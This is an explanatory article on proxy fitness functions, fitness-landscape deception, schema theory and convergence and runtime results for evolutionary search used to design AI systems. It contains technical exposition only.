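# Proxy fitness and deception in evolutionary search for AI systems

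## What does an evolutionary search optimise when it designs an AI system?

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search method loosely modelled on biological evolution. It scores a set of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of those that score well, and repeats the cycle many times. Researchers developed early versions in the 1960s and 1970s for numerical and engineering problems. The method requires only a score for how well each candidate works, not an explanation of why. This makes it suitable for designing AI systems, whose parts are often hard to analyse but easy to run and test.

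The fitness function gives each candidate its score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a metric for which candidates a researcher prefers, and gives the example of a legged robot. An engineer who wants a stable gait might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, then breed from the controllers with the highest scores. Distance before a fall is a sensible measure, but it is not quite the same as a stable gait, and much of what goes wrong in evolutionary design starts from this kind of gap between the measure and the goal.

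### One generation, step by step

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the algorithm short enough to follow in full. The search designs the architecture of a neural network that sorts photographs into classes, choosing which operations the network applies to the image and how they connect.

The run starts with a population of 100 random architectures. To evaluate an architecture, the algorithm builds a small network from it, trains the network for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) and tests it on 5,000 images kept out of training. The architecture's fitness is the share of these images that the network classifies correctly.

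The algorithm then selects a parent by drawing 25 candidates at random from the population and taking the most accurate. The size of this draw sets the selection pressure, which is how strongly reproduction favours higher-scoring candidates. Only the few best reproduce when the draw is large. A draw of one reduces the procedure to a type of random search, because any candidate can become a parent.

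Mutation then copies the parent with one random change, either reconnecting one input inside the network or swapping one operation for another. The algorithm trains and scores this child and adds it to the population, so one member must be removed. The common rule is to discard the worst candidate in the draw. Real and colleagues instead discarded the oldest in the population, because they found that the common rule made the search concentrate on good designs too early. They repeated the cycle until they had evaluated 20,000 networks, which took about seven days on 450 graphics processors.

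In a standard genetic algorithm, the whole population reproduces at once, and each round is a generation. Here each cycle produces one child, so replacing the whole population takes 100 cycles.

Many evolutionary algorithms also use crossover, which mixes two parents. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) describes mutation and crossover for candidate programs stored as trees of variables, constants and functions. Mutation adds or changes an item at one point in a tree, while crossover swaps points between two trees, sometimes with everything below them.

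Elitism is the rule that an algorithm never discards the best candidate found so far. Real and colleagues' age rule violates elitism by removing even the most accurate architecture from the population after 100 cycles, so that only its descendants can remain. They kept a separate record of every network they trained, and the search returned the most accurate one from that record.

### What researchers have evolved

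The oldest target is a network's weights, the numbers that training normally sets. *EvoPref* (2026) traces a line from early work on weights, through methods such as NEAT that also evolve the network's wiring, to compact controllers with only 867 parameters. Large language models have billions, and Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that a simple evolutionary method can fine-tune all of them. Each iteration makes N = 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise εₙ to the weights θ of each copy. Every copy answers the training questions and earns a reward, which the algorithm rescales to a score Zₙ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then moves the weights by

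θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

where α is the step size. No single copy wins. A copy that scores above average pulls the weights in the direction of its own noise, and a copy that scores below average pushes them the other way, so that the method climbs the average fitness of a cloud of nearby models. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that hits a target. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from 31.2% to 66.8% correct, against 55.1% for the best of the reinforcement learning runs on the same model. Training a language model from scratch is another matter: *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that it needs large populations.

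Architecture search now extends beyond image classifiers. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) had a language model propose and write new building blocks for other language models, then trained 1,062 of the resulting designs at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters. Fitness was performance averaged over a set of benchmarks and the different model sizes. *EVOM* (2026) evolves networks for simulated walking robots and scores them by low-fidelity training runs, with a check at full training budget after the search.

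Other searches evolve the training procedure. A search can evolve the loss function, which is the formula that a network minimises as it learns. *Kozax* (2025), which presents a software library for evolving programs, includes a very simple example. The search uses each candidate loss to train a small network on a two-input logic problem, and fitness is the trained network's accuracy on unseen data. A search can also evolve the optimiser, which is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change of weights. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) started from AdamW, a standard optimiser, and mutated its program one statement at a time. Fitness was validation performance on scaled-down training tasks that one chip could finish within 20 minutes. The search produced Lion, a short rule that changes every weight by the same amount, in a direction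 set by a running average of past slopes.

Language models can rewrite text and code, so they now often do the mutating. In the prompt experiments of *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), each candidate is an instruction like one you might give a chatbot. A fixed model follows each instruction to summarise a set of dialogues, and the fitness is ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes Promptbreeder, which also uses a second set of prompts to tell the language model how to alter the first set. The model can write these prompts too.

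The best-known systems for evolving whole programs are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. According to *GoalEvolve* (2026), FunSearch fills in one function inside a fixed program and breeds from several separate populations, whereas AlphaEvolve edits code directly and chooses parents using feedback from multiple evaluators. An evaluator is whatever code, simulator, benchmark or judging model computes the fitness. *ArchAgent* (2026) applied this kind of search to a processor's rules for what to keep in its fast memory. The candidates can also be parts of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) evolves the code an agent uses to store and retrieve information. In one setting, the model that writes new designs is told that a better design is one with higher accuracy on a dataset than the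 best so far, and that this "is the entire criterion."

### The intended objective and its stand-in

The intended objective, U, is what the designer wants from the evolved system, whether or not anyone can compute it. The fitness function, F, is the score the search uses to decide which candidates to keep and vary. An evolutionary search optimises F and responds to U only to the extent that F tracks it.

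The two can be the same, for example when a mathematician wants the largest value of a quantity that a computer can calculate exactly. In AI design they rarely are. When they differ, F is a proxy, a fitness function that stands in for an objective that is too vague or resource-intensive to measure, or that can't be measured at all.

The most obvious reason is the compute required. The final networks that Real and colleagues wanted were larger than those in the search and trained for 600 epochs instead of 25. Giving every candidate the longer schedule would have extended a seven-day search to more than five months, even without the extra compute for larger networks. Chen and colleagues evaluated 20,000 to 30,000 optimisers in each search, and some of the training jobs they had in mind were over 10,000 times larger than their test tasks. They had to use a surrogate, which is a model or shortened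 test that predicts the result of a full evaluation using less compute. Whether such a prediction holds has to be tested. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) says that it depends on whether the small tasks capture the scale and gradient statistics of the real one, and calls for validation across model sizes. The practice continues in *AutoPref* (2026), which evolves training objectives for combinatorial problems and scores candidates by short training runs because every evaluation involves training a network.

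Sometimes nobody can write U down. No formula exists for a good summary, for example, so the search optimises ROUGE-L instead. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues wanted concise answers and set the reward to minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. If the correct answer is "Red", any three characters earn the maximum reward. In some runs, they saw a reinforcement learning method drift into short strings of nonsense symbols, but they did not see this with evolution strategies.

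Even a score that is exact and practical to compute only measures performance on a test set, while the designer cares about performance in later use. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) evolved systems that rank hotels for online shoppers and computed fitness from old search logs. They note that revenue in such logs is itself a proxy and that they did not test how live customers would respond. *ArchAgent* raises a similar concern about processor designs, where the search may overfit and the sample workloads may not represent what the chip will run.

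### Three faults in one table

Suppose a search evolves a prompt for summarising reports. The table lists six invented candidates. A mutation can turn a candidate only into the one directly above or below it. U is the percentage of summaries that readers would find useful, and F is the benchmark score averaged over many evaluations. The last column gives the score from a single evaluation, which is all that most searches have the resources to run.

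| Candidate | U | F | F as measured once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 60 | 58 |
| 2 | 50 | 57 | 63 |
| 3 (start) | 45 | 52 | 52 |
| 4 | 40 | 44 | 45 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 71 |
| 6 | 20 | 90 | 89 |

Candidate 6 has the highest F and the lowest U. It may make the model copy out long passages that happen to overlap with the reference summaries. This kind of mismatch, where some candidates score high on F but low on U, is called misspecification. Chen and colleagues found a form of it in their search for optimisers. Fitness on the small tasks kept rising after performance on a task about 500 times larger had begun to fall. In one run, the fall began only about 15% of the way through the search.

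If the search starts from candidate 3 and there is no measurement error, it moves up the table to candidate 2, because candidate 2 has a higher F than candidate 3 and candidate 4 has a lower one. It then moves to candidate 1 and stops. Candidate 1 is a local optimum, which means that no small change improves it, although better candidates exist further away. Each step has raised F but taken the search further from candidate 6, which has the highest F of all. This is called deception, and it is a property of the fitness landscape, which consists of the candidates, their fitness values and the steps by which variation moves between them. A different mutation rule could therefore remove the deception without changing F. The term does not refer here to an AI model misleading the people who oversee it.

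Deception is hard to demonstrate in a real AI search because nobody knows where the best F lies. Researchers do observe that repeated runs from the same starting point reach different final fitness values. Chen and colleagues ran five searches from AdamW because, they noted, random variation can lead searches to different local optima. The different results are evidence of a rugged fitness landscape, but they don't prove that rising fitness led a search away from the best F.

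The last column shows the remaining fault, measurement error. Candidate 1 has a true score of 60 on F and candidate 2 has 57, but in a single evaluation candidate 1 scored 58 and candidate 2 scored 63 by chance. A search that relies on this evaluation stays at candidate 2 and reports a score of 63, which is 6 points too high.

Patel and Patel documented this at full scale. They first evolved only the loss function of their hotel-ranking system, and results improved steadily on the small sample used for selection. On about 60,000 fresh searches, the final loss functions improved a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1 by 0.0004 to 0.0014, while the measurement noise during selection had been about ±0.007 to 0.009. Random search with the same budget did as well or better. When they raised the number of searches behind each validation score from 1,600 to 6,000, the noise halved, roughly as the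 square-root law of sampling predicts, and the gain on fresh data tripled. They then let the same algorithm alter the whole ranking pipeline, where changes had larger effects, and about 70% of the apparent gains carried over to fresh data.

Repeating a measurement helps only if the errors cancel out. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), a study of error-correcting codes for quantum computers, used a fitness score that included an estimate of how much error a code can withstand. The estimates were too high, and a separate check showed that this part of the score was unreliable. Averaging repeated runs of a biased estimator does not remove the bias, so the bias affects the search much as misspecification does.

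The faults are independent, and fixing one can make the outcome worse. If U replaced F in the table, there would be no misspecification, but the search would still climb from candidate 3 to 2 to 1 and never find candidate 5, the one the designer wants. If the search kept F but could cross the dip at candidate 4, it would pass through candidate 5 and settle on candidate 6. Readers would then find only 20% of the summaries useful, compared with 55% if the search had stayed stuck at candidate 1.

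## When does a fitness function point away from its own best solution?

A fitness function is deceptive when it leads search away from the candidate with the highest F. Whether it does so depends on how the search uses fitness. A hill climber holds one candidate and moves whenever it finds a better neighbour, so it responds to differences in fitness between neighbours. A genetic algorithm with crossover also recombines parts of many candidates, so it responds to which parts tend to occur in high-scoring ones. Researchers first developed a theory of deception for genetic algorithms with crossover, and soon disagreed about whether it described how those algorithms behave.

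### Schemata and building blocks

The theory treats candidates as strings of 0s and 1s. A schema (plural schemata) is a template that fixes some positions in the string and marks the others with an asterisk, meaning either value is allowed. The schema `1***` covers the eight four-bit strings that start with 1, and `11**` covers the four that start with 11. The order of a schema is the number of positions it fixes, and its average fitness is the mean F of all the strings it covers.

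Every four-bit string belongs to 16 schemata, because each position can either keep its value or become an asterisk. Scoring one string therefore gives a little evidence about the average fitness of each of those schemata. John Holland, who introduced the genetic algorithm in 1975, argued that selection uses this evidence without computing the averages. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, set out the resulting building-block hypothesis, which holds that the population first fills with low-order schemata that score well, and crossover then joins them into higher-order schemata that score better still. For example, a parent with a good first half and a parent with a good second half can have a child with both.

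The hypothesis also implies that building blocks can lead away from the best string, as when zeros score better on average at every position but the best string is all ones. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, traces this reasoning to Bethke in 1980 and the word "deceptive" to David Goldberg in 1987. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, summarise Goldberg's original definition, under which a problem is deceptive if combining its lower-order building blocks does not lead to a global optimum.

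*Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search* (Whitley, 1990) made this more exact. In Forrest and Mitchell's restatement, Whitley compares only schemata that fix the same positions, such as `00**`, `01**`, `10**` and `11**`, and calls the one with the highest average fitness the winner. A problem contains deception if the winner for some set of positions conflicts with the winner for a larger set that includes them. It is fully deceptive if all the lower-order winners lead towards the same wrong string.

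### A four-bit trap

The standard example is a trap function, whose value depends only on how many ones a bit string contains. In the four-bit version, 1111 scores 4 and every other string scores 3 minus its number of ones. So 0000 scores 3, a string with a single one scores 2, and the strings with three ones, which are one bit away from the optimum, score 0.

The schema `0***` matches eight strings. One string has no 1s, three have a single 1, three have two 1s and one has three 1s, so the average score is (3 + 3·2 + 3·1 + 0)/8 = 1.5. For `1***` the average is (2 + 3·1 + 3·0 + 4)/8 = 1.125. This is lower even though it includes the top score of 4, because the other seven strings score 2 or less. The same calculation gives the rest of the table, and the averages do not depend on which positions a schema fixes.

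| Order | Schema of zeros | Average F | Schema of ones | Average F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `0***` | 1.5 | `1***` | 1.125 |
| 2 | `00**` | 2 | `11**` | 1.25 |
| 3 | `000*` | 2.5 | `111*` | 2 |
| 4 | `0000` | 3 | `1111` | 4 |

Schemata that mix zeros and ones have a lower average fitness than either entry in their row. Schemata whose fixed bits are all zeros therefore have the highest average at every order below four, which makes the function fully deceptive.

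In a large random population where candidates reproduce in proportion to their fitness, the string 1111 starts with a 1/16 share, or about 6%. Selection raises its share of the parents to 19%, because no other string scores as high. But selection also raises the share of zeros at each position from 50% to 57%. If crossover then shuffles the parents' bits so thoroughly that each position becomes independent of the others, the share of 1111 among the children is 0.43 to the fourth power, or 3.4%. After another round of selection and crossover, it is 1.1%. Selection alone would have made 1111 more common, so the decline comes from combining these scores with this kind of crossover.

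A hill climber that flips one bit at a time can miss 1111 even without crossover. If it starts from any of the 11 strings with two ones or fewer, it removes ones until it reaches 0000, where it stops because every neighbour scores only 2. From the other five strings, it reaches 1111 if it always takes the step with the largest gain.

A single four-bit trap is still easy in practice, because a random population of 50 strings has a 96% chance of already containing 1111. To build harder tests, researchers join many small deceptive functions end to end and add up the scores, as Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993) did with functions that each have two global optima and several deceptive attractors. Ten four-bit traps make a 40-bit problem with 1,024 local optima, only one of which is the global optimum. The same hill climber would find it from about one random start in 113,000. Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry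 adapt the trap to evolved programs in *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution*, and describe such functions as adversarial by design. An algorithm that can solve them should also cope with other problems that are no harder.

### Does schema deception make a problem hard?

Whitley concluded that only problems with some degree of deception are challenging. If he was right, a designer who could rule out deception would face few other difficulties. But John Grefenstette thought the theory of deception had not even established a link between schema averages and difficulty.

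In *Deception Considered Harmful* (1992), he criticized an assumption that he thought much of the theory relied on. Stillwell (2001) quotes it as the "static building block hypothesis", which holds that a genetic algorithm converges on whichever schema has the best average over the whole search space. But selection depends only on the strings in the current population, not on that average, and after a few rounds those strings are no longer a random sample of their schemata.

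Mitchell describes a simple function for which a group of strings can have a different average score in the population than over the whole space. Strings that start with 111 score 2, strings that start with 0 score 1, and all others score 0. Over the whole space, strings starting with 0 average 1 and strings starting with 1 average only 0.5. Selection still fills the population with strings that start with 111, so the observed average for strings starting with 1 soon approaches 2. The function contains deception by Whitley's definition, but it does not mislead the algorithm.

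Stillwell gives the formulas for Grefenstette's two main counterexamples. The first is a problem that the static hypothesis wrongly classes as hard. It has two variables between 0 and 1, each stored in ten bits:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 10x₂² if x₂ < 0.995

f(x₁, x₂) = 2(1 − x₁)² + 10x₂² if x₂ ≥ 0.995

The optimum is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, with a score of 12. The upper formula covers about 99.5% of the space and rewards a large x₁, so the schema averages favour ones in the first ten positions, where the optimum has zeros. A standard genetic algorithm still finds the optimum easily. The variable x₂ carries ten times the weight, so the population converges on x₂ = 1 first. The lower formula then applies to nearly every string, so small values of x₁ score well and the search moves to the optimum.

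In the second counterexample, the schema averages favour the optimum, but the search still fails. The fitness function takes a single ten-bit variable x and equals x² everywhere except at x = 0, where it equals 2¹¹, or 2,048. Any schema that fixes at least one position covers at most 512 strings. If it includes the optimum, that one string raises its average to 4 or more, while no other schema can average more than 1. Schemas containing the optimum therefore always win, so the function is not deceptive by the schema definition. But if the population does not already contain the all-zeros string, selection acts only on x², which leads the search towards x = 1.

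A random population of 100 would include the winning ten-bit string in about 9% of runs, so Stillwell's claim that this problem is impossible for genetic algorithms is too strong at that length. The chance shrinks quickly as strings get longer, which fits Mitchell's report that Grefenstette's non-deceptive problems can be arbitrarily hard.

Grefenstette concluded that deception is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a problem difficult. His examples support this if deception is defined by schema averages, but the second is clearly deceptive if it is defined by paths through the fitness landscape. From almost every starting point in that example, fitness increases away from the optimum. The schema averages hide this because one enormous score dominates them.

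Better evidence shows that a problem can be hard without deception of either kind. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed the Royal Road functions to suit a genetic algorithm. One of them divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks and awards 8 points for each block that consists entirely of ones, so every building block is part of the optimum. Mitchell reports that the genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the best string, while a hill climber that flipped random bits and accepted any change that did not lower the score needed 6,179. Hitchhiking slowed the genetic algorithm. When a string with some complete blocks spread through the population, the zeros elsewhere in it spread too and crowded out complete blocks that other strings had found.

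Forrest and Mitchell came to a similar conclusion about a set of functions, devised by Reiko Tanese, on which genetic algorithms did strikingly badly. They proved that for any set of positions, at least one winning schema contains a global optimum, so these functions cannot be fully deceptive. They attributed the difficulty mainly to overlap between the groups of bits that contribute to the score, and to low-order schemata that carry no information.

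How far this refutes Whitley depends on what he would have counted as challenging. The genetic algorithm did solve the Royal Road after sampling a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ possible strings, and the result mainly shows that a simpler method was ten times faster. The Tanese functions are a stronger counterexample, because the algorithm often failed on them. Forrest and Mitchell also objected to the emphasis on global optima. Some so-called deceptive problems have a second-best peak almost as high as the best, and for many applications either peak would be good enough.

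### Correlating fitness with distance

Jones and Forrest (1995), in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed a measure that does without schemata. Take a sample of candidates, record the fitness F of each and its distance D from the global optimum, and compute the ordinary correlation coefficient

r = cov(F, D) / (σ_F σ_D)

where cov is the covariance and σ a standard deviation. For bit strings, the distance is usually the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. When the aim is to maximise F, a negative r is good news, because fitness rises as the optimum gets closer. A positive r means that fitness tends to rise with distance from the optimum.

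On the four-bit trap, the covariance over all 16 strings is 0.375 and the standard deviations are 1.10 for fitness and 1 for distance, so r is about +0.34. *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) reports that the method classes problems with r above +0.15 as misleading and those with r below −0.15 as straightforward. Values in between are inconclusive, and the user has to inspect a scatter plot of fitness against distance. Jones and Forrest reported that the measure correctly classed easy deceptive problems as easy and hard non-deceptive ones as hard, which schema deception could not do. It was also consistent with the surprising results on the Royal Road and Tanese functions.

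But a single exceptional string can change the coefficient greatly. For Grefenstette's x² function, r over all 1,024 strings is about −0.10, in the range where the measure is inconclusive. In a sample without the all-zeros string, r is about +0.53, a clear warning that fitness leads away from the optimum. A larger sample is more likely to include that string and so hide the problem, although the scatter plot would still show it.

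Altenberg criticized the use of Hamming distance in fitness distance correlation because it doesn't account for how the algorithm moves. He built a function in which fitness falls as the number of switches between 0 and 1 along the string increases, so that 11110000 has one switch and 10101010 has seven. He adjusted the scores until fitness had no visible relationship with Hamming distance from the optimum, a string of all ones. According to fitness distance correlation, this function should be hard for a genetic algorithm.

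Altenberg then ran a genetic algorithm 200 times at each of several string lengths, with single-point crossover and no mutation. At 24 bits it found the optimum every time, after testing about 0.3% of the search space on average. At 50 bits it succeeded in 41% of runs, and the successful runs tested about a billionth of the space. Crossover can join a run of ones from one parent to a run of ones from another, so the population moves easily between strings that are far apart in Hamming distance. When Altenberg measured distance in crossover steps instead, the correlation gave the right prediction. The probability that crossover produces offspring fitter than their parents, which he called evolvability, also gave the right prediction.

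He called the function easy because the algorithm did far better than random search, but not everyone might call a 41% success rate easy. His counterexample also covers only correlations near zero, and he left open whether strongly positive or negative correlations could be misleading too.

The measure also requires the global optimum, which nobody knows in a real AI search. A designer could use the best candidate found so far instead, but if the search has already settled on a local optimum, the correlation may look excellent. In the four-bit trap, treating 0000 rather than 1111 as the optimum changes r from +0.34 to −0.34. Evolvability is easier to estimate because it requires only parents and their offspring, but offspring that keep improving on their parents could still be heading for a local optimum.

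### A practical definition

Lehman and Stanley define a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the desired objective in a reasonable amount of time. This definition, which they developed for tasks such as steering a robot through a maze, does not try to infer difficulty from the structure of a function. They illustrate deception with a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder as you pull. You have to push your fingers further in before you can free them, so a score that rewarded outward movement would discourage the necessary first move.

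The definition suits cases where nobody can compute schema averages or knows the optimum. Forrest and Mitchell had similarly recommended that researchers define "hard" and "easy" by an algorithm's performance until someone had a coherent theory of what causes difficulty.

One objection to Lehman and Stanley's definition is that it makes deception depend on the algorithm. The same fitness function can be deceptive for one reasonable method and harmless for another, or stop being deceptive when a faster computer arrives. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the representation, parameters and search operators all affect performance. They adopt the definition anyway because they want to draw attention to faults in the objective function, which they say misleads the search "by actively pointing the wrong way". That phrase describes something much narrower than slow progress, since a search can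 also run out of time on a function that gives it no direction at all.

Any definition of deception is somewhat relative, because a local optimum exists only with respect to a set of possible steps. But a definition based on the landscape at least specifies those steps. It also identifies what would have to change, whereas a search might fail to finish in reasonable time for several reasons.

A fitness function can be rugged, meaning that neighbouring candidates have very different scores, without pointing away from its best solution. Suppose each ten-bit string has an independent random score. A string is a local optimum if it scores higher than all ten of its neighbours, which has a probability of 1 in 11, so the landscape has about 93 local optima on average. A hill climber will usually get stuck on one of them, but nothing draws it systematically away from the best string. A ten-bit trap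 is smooth by comparison, with only two peaks and a score that changes by exactly one point at nearly every step. Yet all but 11 of its 1,024 strings lead a hill climber to the wrong peak.

In a flat region, neighbours have equal scores, so fitness gives no direction. The Royal Road is flat within each unfinished block, because a block with seven of its eight ones earns nothing. This explains why two other hill climbers in Mitchell's experiment never found the optimum within 256,000 evaluations. They accepted only improvements and restarted from a new random string when none was available, while the successful one could move between strings of equal fitness until it completed a block.

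A deceptive function can also be misspecified, which is a separate fault. Suppose a designer wants as many ones as possible and uses the four-bit trap as the proxy F. F ranks 0000 second best of the 16 strings, although 0000 is the worst by the designer's true objective, U. A better search method would not correct this ranking.

### How representation and mutation change the landscape

Forrest and Mitchell point out that deception is strictly a property of how someone represents a problem. For example, suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 15, and fitness is higher the closer they are to 8. On the number line, nothing misleads a search. In ordinary four-bit binary, however, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so all four bits differ. Flipping any single bit of 0111 gives 6, 5, 3 or 15, all further from 8 than 7 is, so a hill climber that flips one bit at a time gets stuck at 7. Gray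 coding, in which consecutive numbers always differ by one bit, removes this local optimum without changing any candidate's fitness. Jones and Forrest reported that their correlation could indicate when Gray coding would do better than binary.

A new type of mutation can have the same effect. If a mutation can flip all the bits in the four-bit trap at once, 0000 becomes a neighbour of 1111. A hill climber that takes the best available step then reaches the optimum from all 16 strings instead of five.

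Crossover can also determine whether a landscape is easy. *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception* (Louis and Rawlins) defines a class of partially deceptive problems that are easy for a genetic algorithm and hard for hill climbers, and its preliminary comparison of runs with and without crossover supports the claim. On the traps, crossover needs to leave each group of four bits intact. *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that estimates from the current population which bits depend on each other, groups them in a tree and swaps whole groups between parents. A child can then inherit a completed block of ones intact.

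When a language model writes the mutations, a program's neighbours are the programs the model is likely to produce from it. Changing the model or its instructions therefore changes the fitness landscape, even if the evaluator stays the same. The change might open or close a route around a local optimum, and the designer usually can't tell which in advance.

In principle, any problem has a representation that would remove the deception, but Forrest and Mitchell note that finding it is usually intractable. The mutation that flips every bit works on the trap because the trap's designer made the best string the exact opposite of the second best. Choosing such a mutation for a real problem would require knowing how the best solution relates to the second best, and someone who knew that would hardly need to search.

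## What do the convergence theorems guarantee?

Convergence theorems give the conditions under which an algorithm eventually finds the global optimum of F. If mutation has a nonzero chance of turning any candidate into any other, a deceptive landscape can delay the search but can't trap it forever. Runtime theorems estimate how many evaluations the algorithm needs, which is often too many to run in practice.

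### Losing and keeping the best candidate

*Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) studies the standard genetic algorithm on bit strings, with a fixed population size, crossover, a mutation that flips each bit with a fixed probability, and selection in proportion to fitness. The algorithm converges, in Rudolph's definition, if the probability that the current population contains a global optimum approaches 1 as the number of generations grows. He proved that the standard algorithm never converges in this sense, whatever the fitness function, crossover method or starting population. It always converges if it also stores the best string found so far.

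The proof treats the algorithm as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is a whole population. Mutation can turn any population into any other, because every bit has some chance of flipping and some chance of staying the same. Selection has some chance of leaving the population unchanged. The algorithm can therefore get from any population to any other in one generation.

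A finite chain of this kind settles into a long-run distribution in which every state has a positive probability. Some of those states are populations without an optimum, so the probability that the population contains an optimum stays below 1. The algorithm finds and loses the optimum infinitely often.

Rudolph then added a slot that holds the best string so far and takes no part in breeding. Once an optimum enters the slot, it stays there. From every other state, the algorithm still has some chance of finding one, so the probability that the slot lacks an optimum approaches zero.

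Suppose a population without the optimum has a 1% chance of finding it in each generation, and a population with it has a 5% chance of losing it. In the long run, the population contains the optimum in one generation out of six. If the search keeps a copy of the best solution it has found, the chance that it still lacks the optimum after 500 generations is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Real and colleagues kept a record of every network they trained, which preserved the best one just as Rudolph's slot does. In many elitist algorithms, the best candidate also continues to breed. Rudolph's theorems don't cover this case, but he credits Eiben, Aarts and van Hee, and separately Fogel, with convergence proofs for it. Breeding from the best candidate changes how the search proceeds, and he notes that this may help on some problems and hurt on others.

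Changing how fitness is converted into offspring does not remove the need for the stored copy. *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* extends the negative result to several other methods of scaling fitness, and to mutation rates that vary on a schedule but never approach zero. In the limit, every population whose members all have the same fitness still has a positive probability, even if that fitness is poor.

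### How long is eventually?

If the search has a chance of at least q of finding the optimum in each generation, its chance of missing it for t generations in a row is at most (1 − q)ᵗ. This bound goes to zero as t grows for any positive q, but the expected wait can be as long as 1/q generations. Rudolph called convergence a minimum requirement and said that knowing a search converges is of no practical interest, because checking every string in a finite search space also takes finite time.

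The simplest algorithm in runtime theory is the (1+1) EA, named for its one parent and one child. It copies a string of n bits, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and keeps the child if its fitness is at least as high as the parent's. On OneMax, a function whose value is the number of ones in the string, it is fast. When i zeros remain, the chance of flipping one of them and nothing else is at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the next improvement takes at most en/i evaluations on average. Adding these waits for i from n down to 1 gives

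en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

which grows like n log n. According to Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Running-time Analysis of (μ+λ) Evolutionary Combinatorial Optimization Based on Multiple-gain Estimation*, Droste and colleagues proved the same rate of growth for every linear function, in which each bit adds a fixed amount to the score.

The n-bit trap reverses this. Its fitness rises with the number of zeros, except at the all-ones optimum. Once the (1+1) EA reaches all zeros, it rejects every child except an identical copy or the optimum. It can then reach the optimum only by flipping all n bits at once, which has probability (1/n)ⁿ, so the expected wait is nⁿ evaluations.

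| n | OneMax, at most | Trap, from all zeros | Trap, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 10¹⁰ | 1,024 |
| 20 | 196 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| 40 | 465 | 1.2 × 10⁶⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹² |

At a million evaluations per second, random sampling would find the best 20-bit string in about a second on average. The (1+1) EA would need more than three trillion years. It is still certain to succeed eventually, because it keeps the best string it has found and every mutation has some chance of producing the optimum.

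Avoiding repeats makes random sampling about twice as fast. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* gives the black-box complexity of trap problems as (2ⁿ + 1)/2. This is the average number of evaluations the best possible search needs when the scores of non-optimal solutions don't help locate the optimum. On the standard trap, a search that used a mutation flipping every bit would do better.

### Jumping across a gap

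A full trap is an extreme case. Jump functions let researchers set how far the search must move through worse candidates. Eremeev and Topchii (2026), in *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima*, define the function for n bits and a gap of size k as

F = k + (number of ones), if there are at most n − k ones

F = n − (number of ones), if there are more than n − k but fewer than n

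F = n + 1, if every bit is a one

With n = 100 and k = 4, a string with 96 ones scores 100. One more correct bit lowers the score to 3, and the score keeps falling until the last bit becomes a one, which raises it to 101. Every string with 96 ones is therefore a local optimum.

To cross the gap, the (1+1) EA must flip the four remaining zeros and leave the other 96 bits alone. The probability is

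(1/100)⁴ × (99/100)⁹⁶ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁹

so the expected wait is about 2.6 × 10⁸ evaluations. Each extra bit in the gap multiplies the wait by roughly n. At the 20 minutes of chip time that Chen and colleagues allowed for each test of an optimiser, crossing this gap would take about 10,000 years.

Much of the delay comes from the mutation rate. Flipping each bit with probability 4/100 instead of 1/100 cuts the wait to about 2.0 × 10⁷ evaluations, but that choice depends on the size of the gap, which nobody knows in a real problem. Heavy-tailed mutation avoids the guess by picking a new rate at each step, usually low but sometimes very high. For example, the rate can be a/n, where a is a whole number from 1 to n/2 chosen with probability proportional to a^(−1.5). This cuts the wait to about 6.6 × 10⁷ evaluations and doesn't require knowing k. The standard rate still comes up in 43% of steps, so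 the bound for OneMax grows by a factor of at most 2.3.

The same rule helps far more on the 20-bit trap, where it cuts the expected escape time from 10²⁶ evaluations to about 57 million. The first figure is so high because it comes from a mutation rate that almost never makes large changes. Even with this rule, random sampling is more than 50 times faster. Another approach, stagnation detection, starts with the standard rate and raises it whenever the search has gone a long time without improvement.

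### Crossover as a shortcut

High mutation rates flip many bits that were already correct. The algorithm that Eremeev and Topchii analysed uses crossover to restore them. In each round it makes many heavily mutated children of one parent and picks the best. It then crosses that child with the parent many times, taking most bits from the parent, and picks the best result.

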